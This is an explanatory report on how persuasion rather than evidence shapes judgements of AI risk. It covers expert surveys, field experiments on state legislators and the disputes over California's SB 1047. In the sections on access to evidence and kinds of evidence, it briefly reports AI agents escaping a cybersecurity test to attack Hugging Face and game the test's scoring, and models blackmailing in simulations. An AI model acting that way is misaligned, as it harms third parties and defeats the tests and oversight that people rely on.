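# How persuasion rather than evidence shapes public and legislative judgements of AI risk

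## What persuasion and evidence mean in judgements of AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The harms under discussion range from false information and lost jobs to existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, legislators in several countries have had to decide how seriously to take warnings about these harms, and voters which legislators to believe. Very few of them can check the technical claims, so they rely on what researchers, executives, campaigners and journalists tell them.

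### Taking other people's word

A state senator who wants to know whether a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) could help a novice make a dangerous virus cannot find out alone. The experiment would take laboratories, volunteers and months. A handful of companies own the strongest models and most of the records of how they behave. Outside specialists face a milder version of this problem. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated, but at OpenAI's invitation, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Voters know less to begin with.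 *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a Pew poll in which only a small share of Americans could pick out AI in everyday examples.

Deferring to experts is sensible. An engineer's warning about a dam is a good reason to think the dam unsafe, provided that she would not have given it about a safe dam. Deferring is harder when experts disagree. In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five things a novice might use to choose between rival experts: how well each side argues and answers the other, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

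All five are hard to apply to AI risk. The arguments are technical, the field is split, and people with excellent credentials stand on both sides. Conflicts of interest are widespread. SMARTmania's article notes that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers of an interview to be suspicious because an AI laboratory pays her. Track records help a little. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, point out that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters expected it. Forecasts of what AI can do can therefore be scored, but nobody has a track record on human extinction.

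Expert opinion is also better evidence about facts than about trade-offs. Brauner and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate scenarios drawn from a set of 71, from AI that diagnoses illness to AI that decides legal cases. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit when forming an overall opinion. A voter who adopts the experts' overall opinion adopts that weighting along with their view of the facts, but knowing how a neural network works does not make anyone's weighting right.

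### How persuasion works

Evidence is any observation, test or sound argument that makes a claim about AI risk more or less likely to be true. Persuasion is any communication that changes a judgement, whether or not it contains evidence. The two overlap a good deal. For example, a clear account of a well-run trial is both.

A cue is a feature of the message or the speaker, such as fame, confidence or party, that people use instead of checking the claim. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares recount that hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no argument, so readers had only the signatories' names to judge it by.

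A narrative is a story about particular people or events that conveys a general claim. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, such as ethics, economics or rivalry with China. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his earlier employer, of racing to build systems they could not control. His departure gave the press a narrative, and the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) opened with it. Coxon framed the race as companies gambling recklessly with people's lives. Someone else could have framed the same race as one that America must not lose.

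In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that an assembly would choose him over a doctor if the two competed for a post as physician. Socrates gets him to concede that this would work only with an audience that knows no medicine.

In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking a message through. People do this when they have both the motivation (the matter affects them) and the ability (they have time, some knowledge and no distraction). Whether the message persuades them then depends on how good its arguments are, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. When motivation or ability is low, people rely on cues other than the arguments, which is the peripheral route. Most real judgements fall somewhere between the two. Opinions formed through careful thought tend to last longer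 and resist counterarguments better.

An experiment that Petty and Cacioppo published with Rachel Goldman in 1981 shows the mechanism. They played students a recorded case for a compulsory examination in the final year. Some students heard that the examination might start the next year, in time to affect them, and others that it was ten years off. The arguments were strong for some and weak for others, and the supposed source was either a national commission on higher education or a class at a local high school. Students who might have to sit the examination were influenced mainly by the quality of the arguments, and the rest mainly by the prestige of the source.

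A legislator considering an AI bill may care as much as the students with an examination ahead of them and still lack the ability to weigh the case, so she relies on cues. Careful thought also has limits. Petty and Cacioppo sorted arguments into strong and weak by testing them on other students and noting which ones prompted favourable thoughts, so "strong" in this research means convincing to an attentive listener. A tightly reasoned case for or against expecting an AI catastrophe can persuade attentive people and still rest on a false premise that none of them can test.

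### Four kinds of evidence, and a dilemma

Observed incidents are the most concrete evidence on AI risk. The July attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can break into a real company without anyone telling them to. But one incident cannot show how often such attacks will happen or how much worse they could get.

In a controlled test, researchers set the conditions and watch what a model does. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that Anthropic's staff have seen models engage in blackmail in simulated environments, but cautions that such experiments do not show that today's systems can escape into the real world. That is a fair reading of the simulations, but it is harder to accept as a general rule since the July attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test.

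Forecasts estimate how likely future events are. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, though he said the risk from current models was low. Theoretical arguments give reasons for expecting a risk. The usual one is that a system with a goal may take harmful steps to reach it, so the danger grows as people hand over more decisions. Unlike incidents and tests, this argument can cover systems that do not exist yet, but it depends on its premises being true.

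Newspapers tend to run estimates, arguments and incidents together. The Los Angeles Times explainer gives the 10% figure, the argument about goals and the attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents within a few paragraphs of one another, and a hurried reader could easily take the attack as confirmation of the figure. The investigators found that the agents had joined in mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it. That confirms one premise of the argument about goals, but it is very little evidence of whether the right number is 10%, 1% or 50%.

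Arguments and forecasts about AI risk are available early, while evidence from incidents comes later, sometimes only once the harm has happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI summit commissioned the report series; 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed. The dilemma is that AI systems gain abilities faster than researchers can gather evidence about the risks. A government that waits for proof may act too late to prevent the damage, but one that acts early may pass the wrong law, burdening useful work and still missing the danger. *The AI evidence dilemma*, One Giant Leap's summary for general readers, reduces this to the question of how much evidence anyone should need before acting.

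The report leaves that question to politicians. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page that it updated in June 2026. The answer must depend on how bad the harm would be, how easily a legislature could repeal a mistaken rule, and how soon better evidence is likely to appear. People can demand more evidence in order to stall, or call for urgency in order to avoid scrutiny, though either position can also be sincere. In California, the meaning of "evidence-based" AI policy was itself disputed.

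### What AI researchers believe

AI researchers disagree about the risk, so a layperson cannot simply adopt the field's opinion. The longest-running attempt to measure their views comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. In October 2023 it collected answers from 2,778 of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the results and checked whether some groups had been more likely to reply than others. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean 16.2%. At least half the respondents said 5% or less, while a minority gave figures high enough to raise the mean to about three times the median. IFLScience's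 *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* mistakenly called the 5% a mean, which hides how much higher that minority's estimates were.

Critics objected to the question itself. The complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* was that such a framing promotes the idea it asks about. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers objections to the method and concedes that a terse write-up of the 2022 survey may have contributed to the misunderstandings.

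AI Impacts sent out the next round of its survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, gives the details. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about one in ten; 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. On the general question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

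The doubled median may reflect only a modest shift in opinion. The mean rose by only about two points, and because people like round numbers, a median can move from 5% to 10% when a modest share of respondents shifts. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, had already put the chance above 10%. Researchers at the frontier companies are probably under-represented, since those companies publish less than they used to, and the answers predate every model released in 2025 and 2026. Wording also matters enormously on some topics. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but expected the automation of every occupation only by 2098. The researchers who ran the survey are not sure why these answers differ so much.

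*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several figures for AI risk that individual insiders gave in autumn 2026. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, see their peers' reasoning and revise their ratings. Their 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The insiders' figures and the Delphi estimates measure different things.

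| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | median 10% | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no date | Portfolio |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | extinction | within a decade | Financial Express |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | extinction | no date | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
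| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (at second hand) | 70% | extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | within three years | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | over 10% for each of 18 risks | over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | IDM |

Three rows contain a 10% figure, and it means something different in each. A campaigner who says that experts see a 10% chance of disaster could be quoting any of the three.

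In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. The commentator Richard Hanania concluded in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, that the field cannot agree on anything, which leaves non-experts with no consensus to trust. One reader replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, a serious effort to reduce the risk. That reply has some merit, but the researchers did not agree on policy either. When asked what pace of development would make them most hopeful about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. They agreed more about research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety. Forecasters with measured track records also disagree about extinction.

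Survey results also depend on whom a pollster counts as an expert. Pew found in 2025 that 56% of its AI experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), only 33% of practitioners took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, also described in Portfolio, just 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Yet half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe. These findings are compatible, since a person may take a remote danger seriously and still worry more about fake videos. A speaker who cites only one of them is choosing how to frame researchers' views.

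### Four questions for each case

Judging a claim about AI risk requires knowing exactly what the speaker claimed. "AI could end humanity", "this bill will drive companies out of the state" and "the people behind this warning want to sell something" need quite different support, and people often exaggerate a claim when they repeat it.

Whether a judgement of AI risk was sound depends on the evidence available at the time. A warning that later events confirm may have been a guess, and a reasonable doubt is still reasonable if an incident follows.

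What moved the audience is the hardest thing to establish. Legislators seldom explain their votes fully, and people are poor at identifying their own reasons, so a randomised experiment is better evidence of this than a confident account by a campaigner who won.

A formal procedure, a review by experts or a deliberation among citizens who have time to study the matter might correct a judgement. A judgement that nothing corrected may still have been right, even if persuasion produced it, since Gorgias could have talked the assembly into the proper treatment.

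## An email experiment with 7,300 state legislative offices

In late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed the offices of all US state legislators, more than 7,300 of them, about AI policy to compare how well stories and expert information engaged legislators. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reported that a story about AI engaged them as well as expert information did.

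This was a field experiment, in which legislative offices received randomly assigned emails among their ordinary mail. Because the assignment was random, any difference in response too large to be chance must come from the emails themselves. The Schiffs also preregistered the study, putting their plans on record in advance so that they could not search afterwards for whichever comparison came out best.

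### What the offices received

The Schiffs worked with a non-partisan AI think tank and wrote six versions of the email, combining three strategies with two frames. The frames stressed either technological competition or the ethical implications of AI. The first strategy was a narrative. Their article for the London School of Economics gives two examples, the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition and the growing competition between the United States and China. The second strategy was expert information, which consisted of neutral facts about AI with fact sheets attached. The third was a control, which contained only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Every version invited the legislator to a webinar that the Schiffs hosted in December 2021.

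The researchers then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives by 34%, but these two effects did not differ reliably from each other.

The practical size of those increases depends on how many offices engaged with the control email, and both the abstract and the LSE article give only relative increases. If 5% of control offices engaged, the narrative would have added 1.7 percentage points and the expert information 1.4. If 20% did, the gains would be 6.8 and 5.6 points. In either case, most offices would have ignored the email, whichever version they received. The gap between the two strategies would be about a third of a point in the first case and a little over one point in the second. With some 2,400 offices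 per strategy (assuming an even split), chance could easily produce a gap of either size.

Legislators showed no detectable difference in engagement between emails that emphasized the ethics of AI and emails that emphasized economic competition, and this held in both parties. The result surprised the Schiffs because so much official talk about AI at the time was about innovation.

Legislators engaged more if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions, or if their state had not yet passed laws on AI. The Schiffs did not assign these characteristics at random, so other differences between the states may explain the pattern. Whatever the cause, the legislatures with the least expertise of their own, which presumably need outside information most, were also the hardest to reach by email.

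### What a click can't tell us

In the LSE article, the Schiffs call narratives "at least as persuasive as expert information". "Engaging" would have been a safer word. A click shows that someone, possibly an aide, was curious. The experiment did not measure whether the emails changed legislators' beliefs about AI or their votes.

The comparison is also imperfect because the offices were offered different things to read. The webinar was the same for every office, but those that received a narrative could click on a story, while those that received expert information could click on a fact sheet. The experiment therefore compares interest in two kinds of reading material, and a legislator who opens a fact sheet may go on to reason quite differently from one who opens a story.

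The Schiffs also did not test whether legislators fall for misleading stories, because their experiment did not use one. Police did arrest Williams, and his case is evidence that facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest, although it cannot show how often that happens. None of the examples the Schiffs describe concerned human extinction, so we can infer little from the result about how a legislator in 2026 would respond to a warning about it.

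### Experiments that measured positions

Adam Zelizer got closer to legislators' actual decisions by working as an unpaid intern. In 2015, as a doctoral student, he joined the Veterans Caucus of a Southern state legislature that he has never named. From 16 real bills on veterans' affairs, he randomly chose four for each of 76 legislators and briefed each legislator in person on those four. A briefing consisted of a one-page research report on each bill and about 15 minutes of conversation. Zelizer then checked which bills each legislator cosponsored, meaning publicly signed up to support. Campaigners later used personal briefings with UK parliamentarians too.

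Zelizer reported in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) that briefings raised cosponsorship by 60%. The increase was about five percentage points. According to his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), legislators cosponsored 8.1% of the bills on which he had not briefed them and 13.5% of those on which he had. He told Matt Grossmann, host of the Niskanen Center's podcast *The Science of Politics*, that he had to talk to about 20 legislators to gain one cosponsor.

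One bill contained a serious drafting error, and the briefings on it were critical. Legislators who heard about the error were 16 points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. This is the best sign in the study that the content of a briefing mattered, since attention from a friendly intern alone should have raised support for every bill. But it is a single bill, and Zelizer warns against relying on a case he picked out after the fact. The sponsor had also corrected the error before the vote, so the briefed legislators were apparently still holding back from a bill that had been fixed.

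The briefings mainly persuaded legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. Those unlikely to support a bill remained unconvinced, so better information widened the gap in support between the two groups. Zelizer had expected a result like this because theories of how legislators share information predict that people learn most easily from those who think like them.

Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 to see whether the effect would spread. Legislators in this statehouse shared offices, and when he pooled the two years he found that briefing one legislator also moved the office mate, by about 60% as much. Some legislators therefore changed position because of what a colleague told them, without hearing the briefing. Christian Fong, whom Grossmann also interviewed, found something similar in the US Congress. When a member joined a committee mid-session, colleagues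 who usually cosponsored that member's bills began to vote with the member more often on the committee's subjects. Using a colleague's position as a cue is sensible if the colleague is well informed.

Veterans' bills are popular and get little publicity, and Zelizer cautions that legislators may be harder to sway on contested issues. Nathan Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed state and local policymakers about three issues that are more contested: needle exchanges, genetically modified food and rent control. On each issue, a random half of respondents were also told, in one sentence, that university experts had examined the matter and concluded that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that genetically modified food is safe to eat, or that rent control does not make affordable housing more available overall.

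That sentence moved policy preferences towards the experts' conclusion by 8 points out of 100 on modified food and 9 on rent control, according to Lee's online appendix, which gives the sample as 690. That is about half a step on a seven-step scale from strong support to strong opposition. The shift on needle exchanges was 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reran Lee's code for *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and reproduced his results almost perfectly. Their check rules out serious calculation errors, but it did not test the effect on new people.

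Lee's respondents read only what experts had concluded, with no data or argument. Lee describes them as updating on expert evidence, but in this report's terms they were responding to a cue. The cue was good because it reflected real agreement among specialists. AI researchers are too divided over extinction risk to offer legislators an equally clear one.

In *Does Expert Opinion Matter to Politicians?*, a summary for the American Political Science Association, Gaines takes Lee's results as a sign that expert opinion can overcome partisan bias. Lee is more cautious in his appendix. He found no reliable difference between the parties on his main measure, but members of the party that already agreed with the experts had less room to move toward the experts' view, which could hide a difference. When he counted who ended up agreeing with the experts, Republicans moved further than Democrats on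 rent control, where the experts' conclusion suited Republicans.

A newer experiment varied the quality of the evidence. Daniel Bergan and three colleagues showed 232 elected local officials either strong evidence for a policy, drawn from several large studies, or weak evidence, such as a single small study or an anecdotal report. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* reports that strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. For cash assistance to poorer residents, the weak evidence was a local news story about one programme in Birmingham, Alabama.

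Anecdotes do worse here than in the Schiffs' emails, perhaps because the studies measured different outcomes. A story can get an official to open an email without changing the official's view of a policy. *When Tried and True Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) tested stories in favour of public investment in childcare on state legislators and found that the stories could even reduce support. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because neither study concerned AI and Bergan studied local officials rather than state legislators.

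### How party cues enter

Policymakers' party predicted their views better than anything Lee told them. Among respondents who had not read the sentence about experts, Republicans and Democrats differed by 29 points on both needle exchanges and rent control. AI was unusual in 2021 because neither party was closely identified with it, so legislators had few party cues to follow.

The Schiffs followed their emails with a survey, which they analysed with the political scientist Robin Jacobson. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states. Both parties wanted action, and 65% of all respondents thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait. The parties differed over particular uses of AI and over how government should regulate it.

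| Legislators who said that | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| the risks of personalised recommendations outweigh the benefits | 53% | 48% |
| the risks of autonomous vehicles outweigh the benefits | 28% | 31% |
| the risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| the risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |
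| they prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% |

Only about 2% of legislators replied, and people who answer a survey about AI policy probably care about it more than most. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the sample is also too small to prove that the parties agree, because a gap of less than about 16 points could be chance. The gaps on police and weapons are far larger.

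Jacobson and the Schiffs also studied the passage of state AI laws, where party cues emerged partway through the debate. In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased. Opponents disputed that, and one witness called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". The sponsor, a Republican, then shifted the argument to transparency, saying that nobody could see how the software weighed its factors. He dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously.

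Legislators who had opposed the bill also began to take an interest after a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union told the committee about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The testimony was not part of a randomised experiment, so its effect is uncertain, but the Schiffs' count of clicks could not measure this kind of influence. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, played a central part in drafting the bill. Its members lose business when courts release more defendants without bail, which is a reason to check the argument for transparency but does not make that argument wrong.

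In Illinois, regulating AI in job interviews became more partisan as the rules for employers grew stricter. In 2019, both parties backed a bill that made employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the parties agreed less in 2019 than they appeared to. Democrats may have seen notification as a first step toward stricter rules, and Republicans as a way to prevent them.

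Colorado showed the opposite pattern. A 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote. At its hearing, insurance associations were on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other, and no academics testified. The next year, a bill restricting facial recognition in schools and police forces won more Republican support. Six academics testified, all in favour of the restrictions. Their testimony may not explain the difference in support, because the bills also covered different subjects, and the later one restrained the government rather than private business.

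Jacobson and the Schiffs call one tactic in these cases "subsystem shopping": advocates attach an AI bill to the policy area where the politics favour it most. Colorado's sponsors combined policing with schools, which made it harder for legislators to fall back on their usual positions about crime. The tactic works best while an issue is new. All four cases in the study ended in laws, so they cannot show how often party loyalty defeated a bill, but the researchers believe there has been less room for cooperation since 2022. One reason is that AI developers have learned to lobby and become much better organised. When Colorado considered its facial recognition bill, only two witnesses spoke against it, one from a security trade association and one from Clearview AI, a young company with little experience of statehouses.

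## California's SB 1047: disputed claims and a veto

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and investors and AI companies campaigned against it that summer. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Much of the argument was over claims about what the bill said, which anyone can check against its text.

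### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if this took at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost more than $10 million. In June 2024, no model was known to have reached the main threshold, and the most advanced ones had used about a tenth of that computing power.

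The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how the developer would test it for danger. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from acts by a model with little human oversight that would be crimes if a person committed them. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

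The bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents within 72 hours and let employees warn the state attorney general. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

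LegiScan's *Votes* and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* record most of the steps from introduction to veto.

| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it 32–1, with seven senators not voting |
| 18 June | The Assembly's privacy committee approves it 8–0, with amendments |
| 2 July | The Assembly's judiciary committee approves it 9–1 |
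| 15 August | Wiener announces further amendments |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate approves the amended bill 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill reaches Newsom |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

The June amendments required outside audits and ended an exemption for developers who certified, before training a model, that it would be harmless. The August amendments mostly weakened the bill. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that they removed a criminal penalty and a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. They also restricted lawsuits over poor safety practices that had not yet caused harm, a change Anthropic had requested. Even so, Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine. Votes in favour fell by only two, so much of the new opposition may have come from senators who had not voted the first time.

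LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between 5 June and 22 August. A claim about the bill that was wrong in September may therefore have been right in May, so it is fairest to judge each claim against the version that was current when someone made it.

### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

In June 2024 the start-up accelerator Y Combinator circulated a letter against the bill, claiming that a perjury penalty meant developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". About 140 AI start-ups signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*.

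The bill did contain a perjury clause at the time. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the hearing on 18 June, reproduces it. The clause required a senior officer of the company to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that it was complying with the law. The certificate had to describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them.

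The letter's claim was false when Y Combinator made it, because perjury in California means stating as true something you know is false. An officer who saw a model fail its tests and certified that it had passed could have gone to prison, but one who certified that tests had found no danger, and believed it, would have committed no crime even if a terrorist later misused the model.

On 1 July, Wiener (2024) called the claim by the accelerator Y Combinator a scare tactic in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He pointed out that people sign tax returns and driver's licence applications on the same terms. His letter also went to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which had warned of criminal liability for start-ups.

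Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer replied on 2 August in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), accepting that perjury requires wilfulness but making a narrower argument. Officers would have to swear to judgements about the size of future harms, which nobody can state precisely, and might fear prosecution for leaving out some disaster, however unlikely. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, and the state would then learn very little from the certificates. Large companies could afford that legal advice more easily than small ones.

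This is a much better argument than Y Combinator's. Leaving out a remote possibility in good faith would still not be perjury, but fear of an investigation can change what people do even if a conviction is very unlikely. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* raised the related difficulty that developers would have to swear that their protections were "appropriate" when leading researchers disagreed about what that meant.

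Other opponents made the jail claim with varying accuracy. In August the venture capital association NVCA (2024) warned of possible imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities, which was nearly accurate if the misrepresentation was deliberate. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* correctly said that perjury carries up to four years' imprisonment, but suggested that developers might face a perjury investigation because a criminal had used their model to write a phishing email. It compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber used a Mustang. The comparison fails because the developer's crime would have been lying on the certificate, regardless of how anyone used the model.

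Wiener's August amendments replaced the criminal penalty for perjury with civil penalties, though his office said at the time that opponents had misrepresented the original clause. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that the change would probably have made little practical difference, since prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win them.

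Brookings also examines opponents' claim that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could cause catastrophe. A group of Caltech researchers called this virtually impossible. The bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. In August the Legislature replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. Brookings thinks the misreading probably helped bring about this change, which made the duty clearer but probably less demanding.

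Another complaint about certification was sound. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a developer seeking the exemption for harmless models had to certify that a model was harmless before training it, when it could not yet be tested. The committee's analysts agreed that this was confusing, and the June amendments removed the exemption.

### Start-ups and the fine-tuning gap

Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that the bill did not apply to start-ups, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. He was right about the great majority of start-ups, but a company could also become subject to the bill in a second way, which he did not mention.

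A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model could also become responsible for it. Until August, the only threshold was 3 × 10^25 calculations, with no minimum cost. If 10^26 calculations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, far beyond a typical start-up's budget but well below the figure Wiener kept citing. Elsewhere in the same letter he mentioned companies that used "massive amounts of compute" for fine-tuning, so he knew of the exception.

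Andreessen Horowitz identified the missing minimum but exaggerated its importance. The firm claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the bill defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one using more computing power than a set threshold. A start-up that made small changes to a large company's model therefore had no duties as a developer. The firm also counted three existing models above the threshold of 3 × 10^25, but it had compared the computing power used to train entire models with a threshold for fine-tuning.

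The firm was right that a start-up can be large. It had invested in several young AI companies that had each raised well over $100 million, and the bill would have covered any that spent that much on computing for one model. Neither letter discussed whether a company with that much money deserves the protection people want for start-ups.

According to Brookings, the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill may be the claim that it directly covered small businesses, start-ups and academics. Brookings rightly faults Andreessen Horowitz for misreading the definition of a developer, but does not mention that the firm had found a real gap, which the Legislature closed in August by adding the $10 million minimum.

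Wiener also understated the state's power to sue. His July letter said that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. According to the committee's analysis, an imminent threat to public safety was enough. Brookings goes further and says that, until the August amendments, the bill let the state sue over negligent practices before any harm occurred. Fortune's Sharon Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, repeated Wiener's version without checking it against the bill.

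### Open models and the shutdown rule

Anyone can download an open model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the company that published it cannot switch off those copies. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune on 6 August that the bill's "kill switch" would therefore end open AI development.

When Li wrote, the bill required a developer to be able to shut down three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer". Wiener understood this to exempt any copy the developer no longer controlled, and had told the investors in July that an amendment made this "crystal clear". Andreessen Horowitz replied that only the third item was limited to models under the developer's control, so the second could include a model that people had already downloaded.

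The bill's wording allowed both readings, though Wiener's intention may have been clear all along. The third item counted an unmodified copy among the versions it covered, which supports Wiener's reading, but a court would also have to give the second item some meaning. Brookings, which treats other claims about the bill as plain errors, calls this one ambiguous. The Legislature added "controlled by a developer" to the second item as well in the final text.

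The bill's final text still exposed developers of open models to legal risk through the duty of reasonable care. Brookings notes that people can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a company found that its model could help someone attack a power grid once the safeguards were gone, and released the model anyway, a jury might well decide that the company had failed to take reasonable care. The bill would have discouraged such a release without banning open models, and whether that was a defect depends on how dangerous the model is.

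Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face supported the aim of making developers accountable but told Goldman that the bill misunderstood who those developers were. He said that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train large models, and that their work helps outsiders understand the technology. These groups would have had the same duties as a large company if they crossed the bill's thresholds.

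### Would companies leave California?

Y Combinator's letter said that the bill would not apply to companies outside California, giving developers a "massive incentive" to leave. Wiener replied that it covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Neither statement appears in the bill, whose definition of a developer and list of duties do not mention where a company is based or does business.

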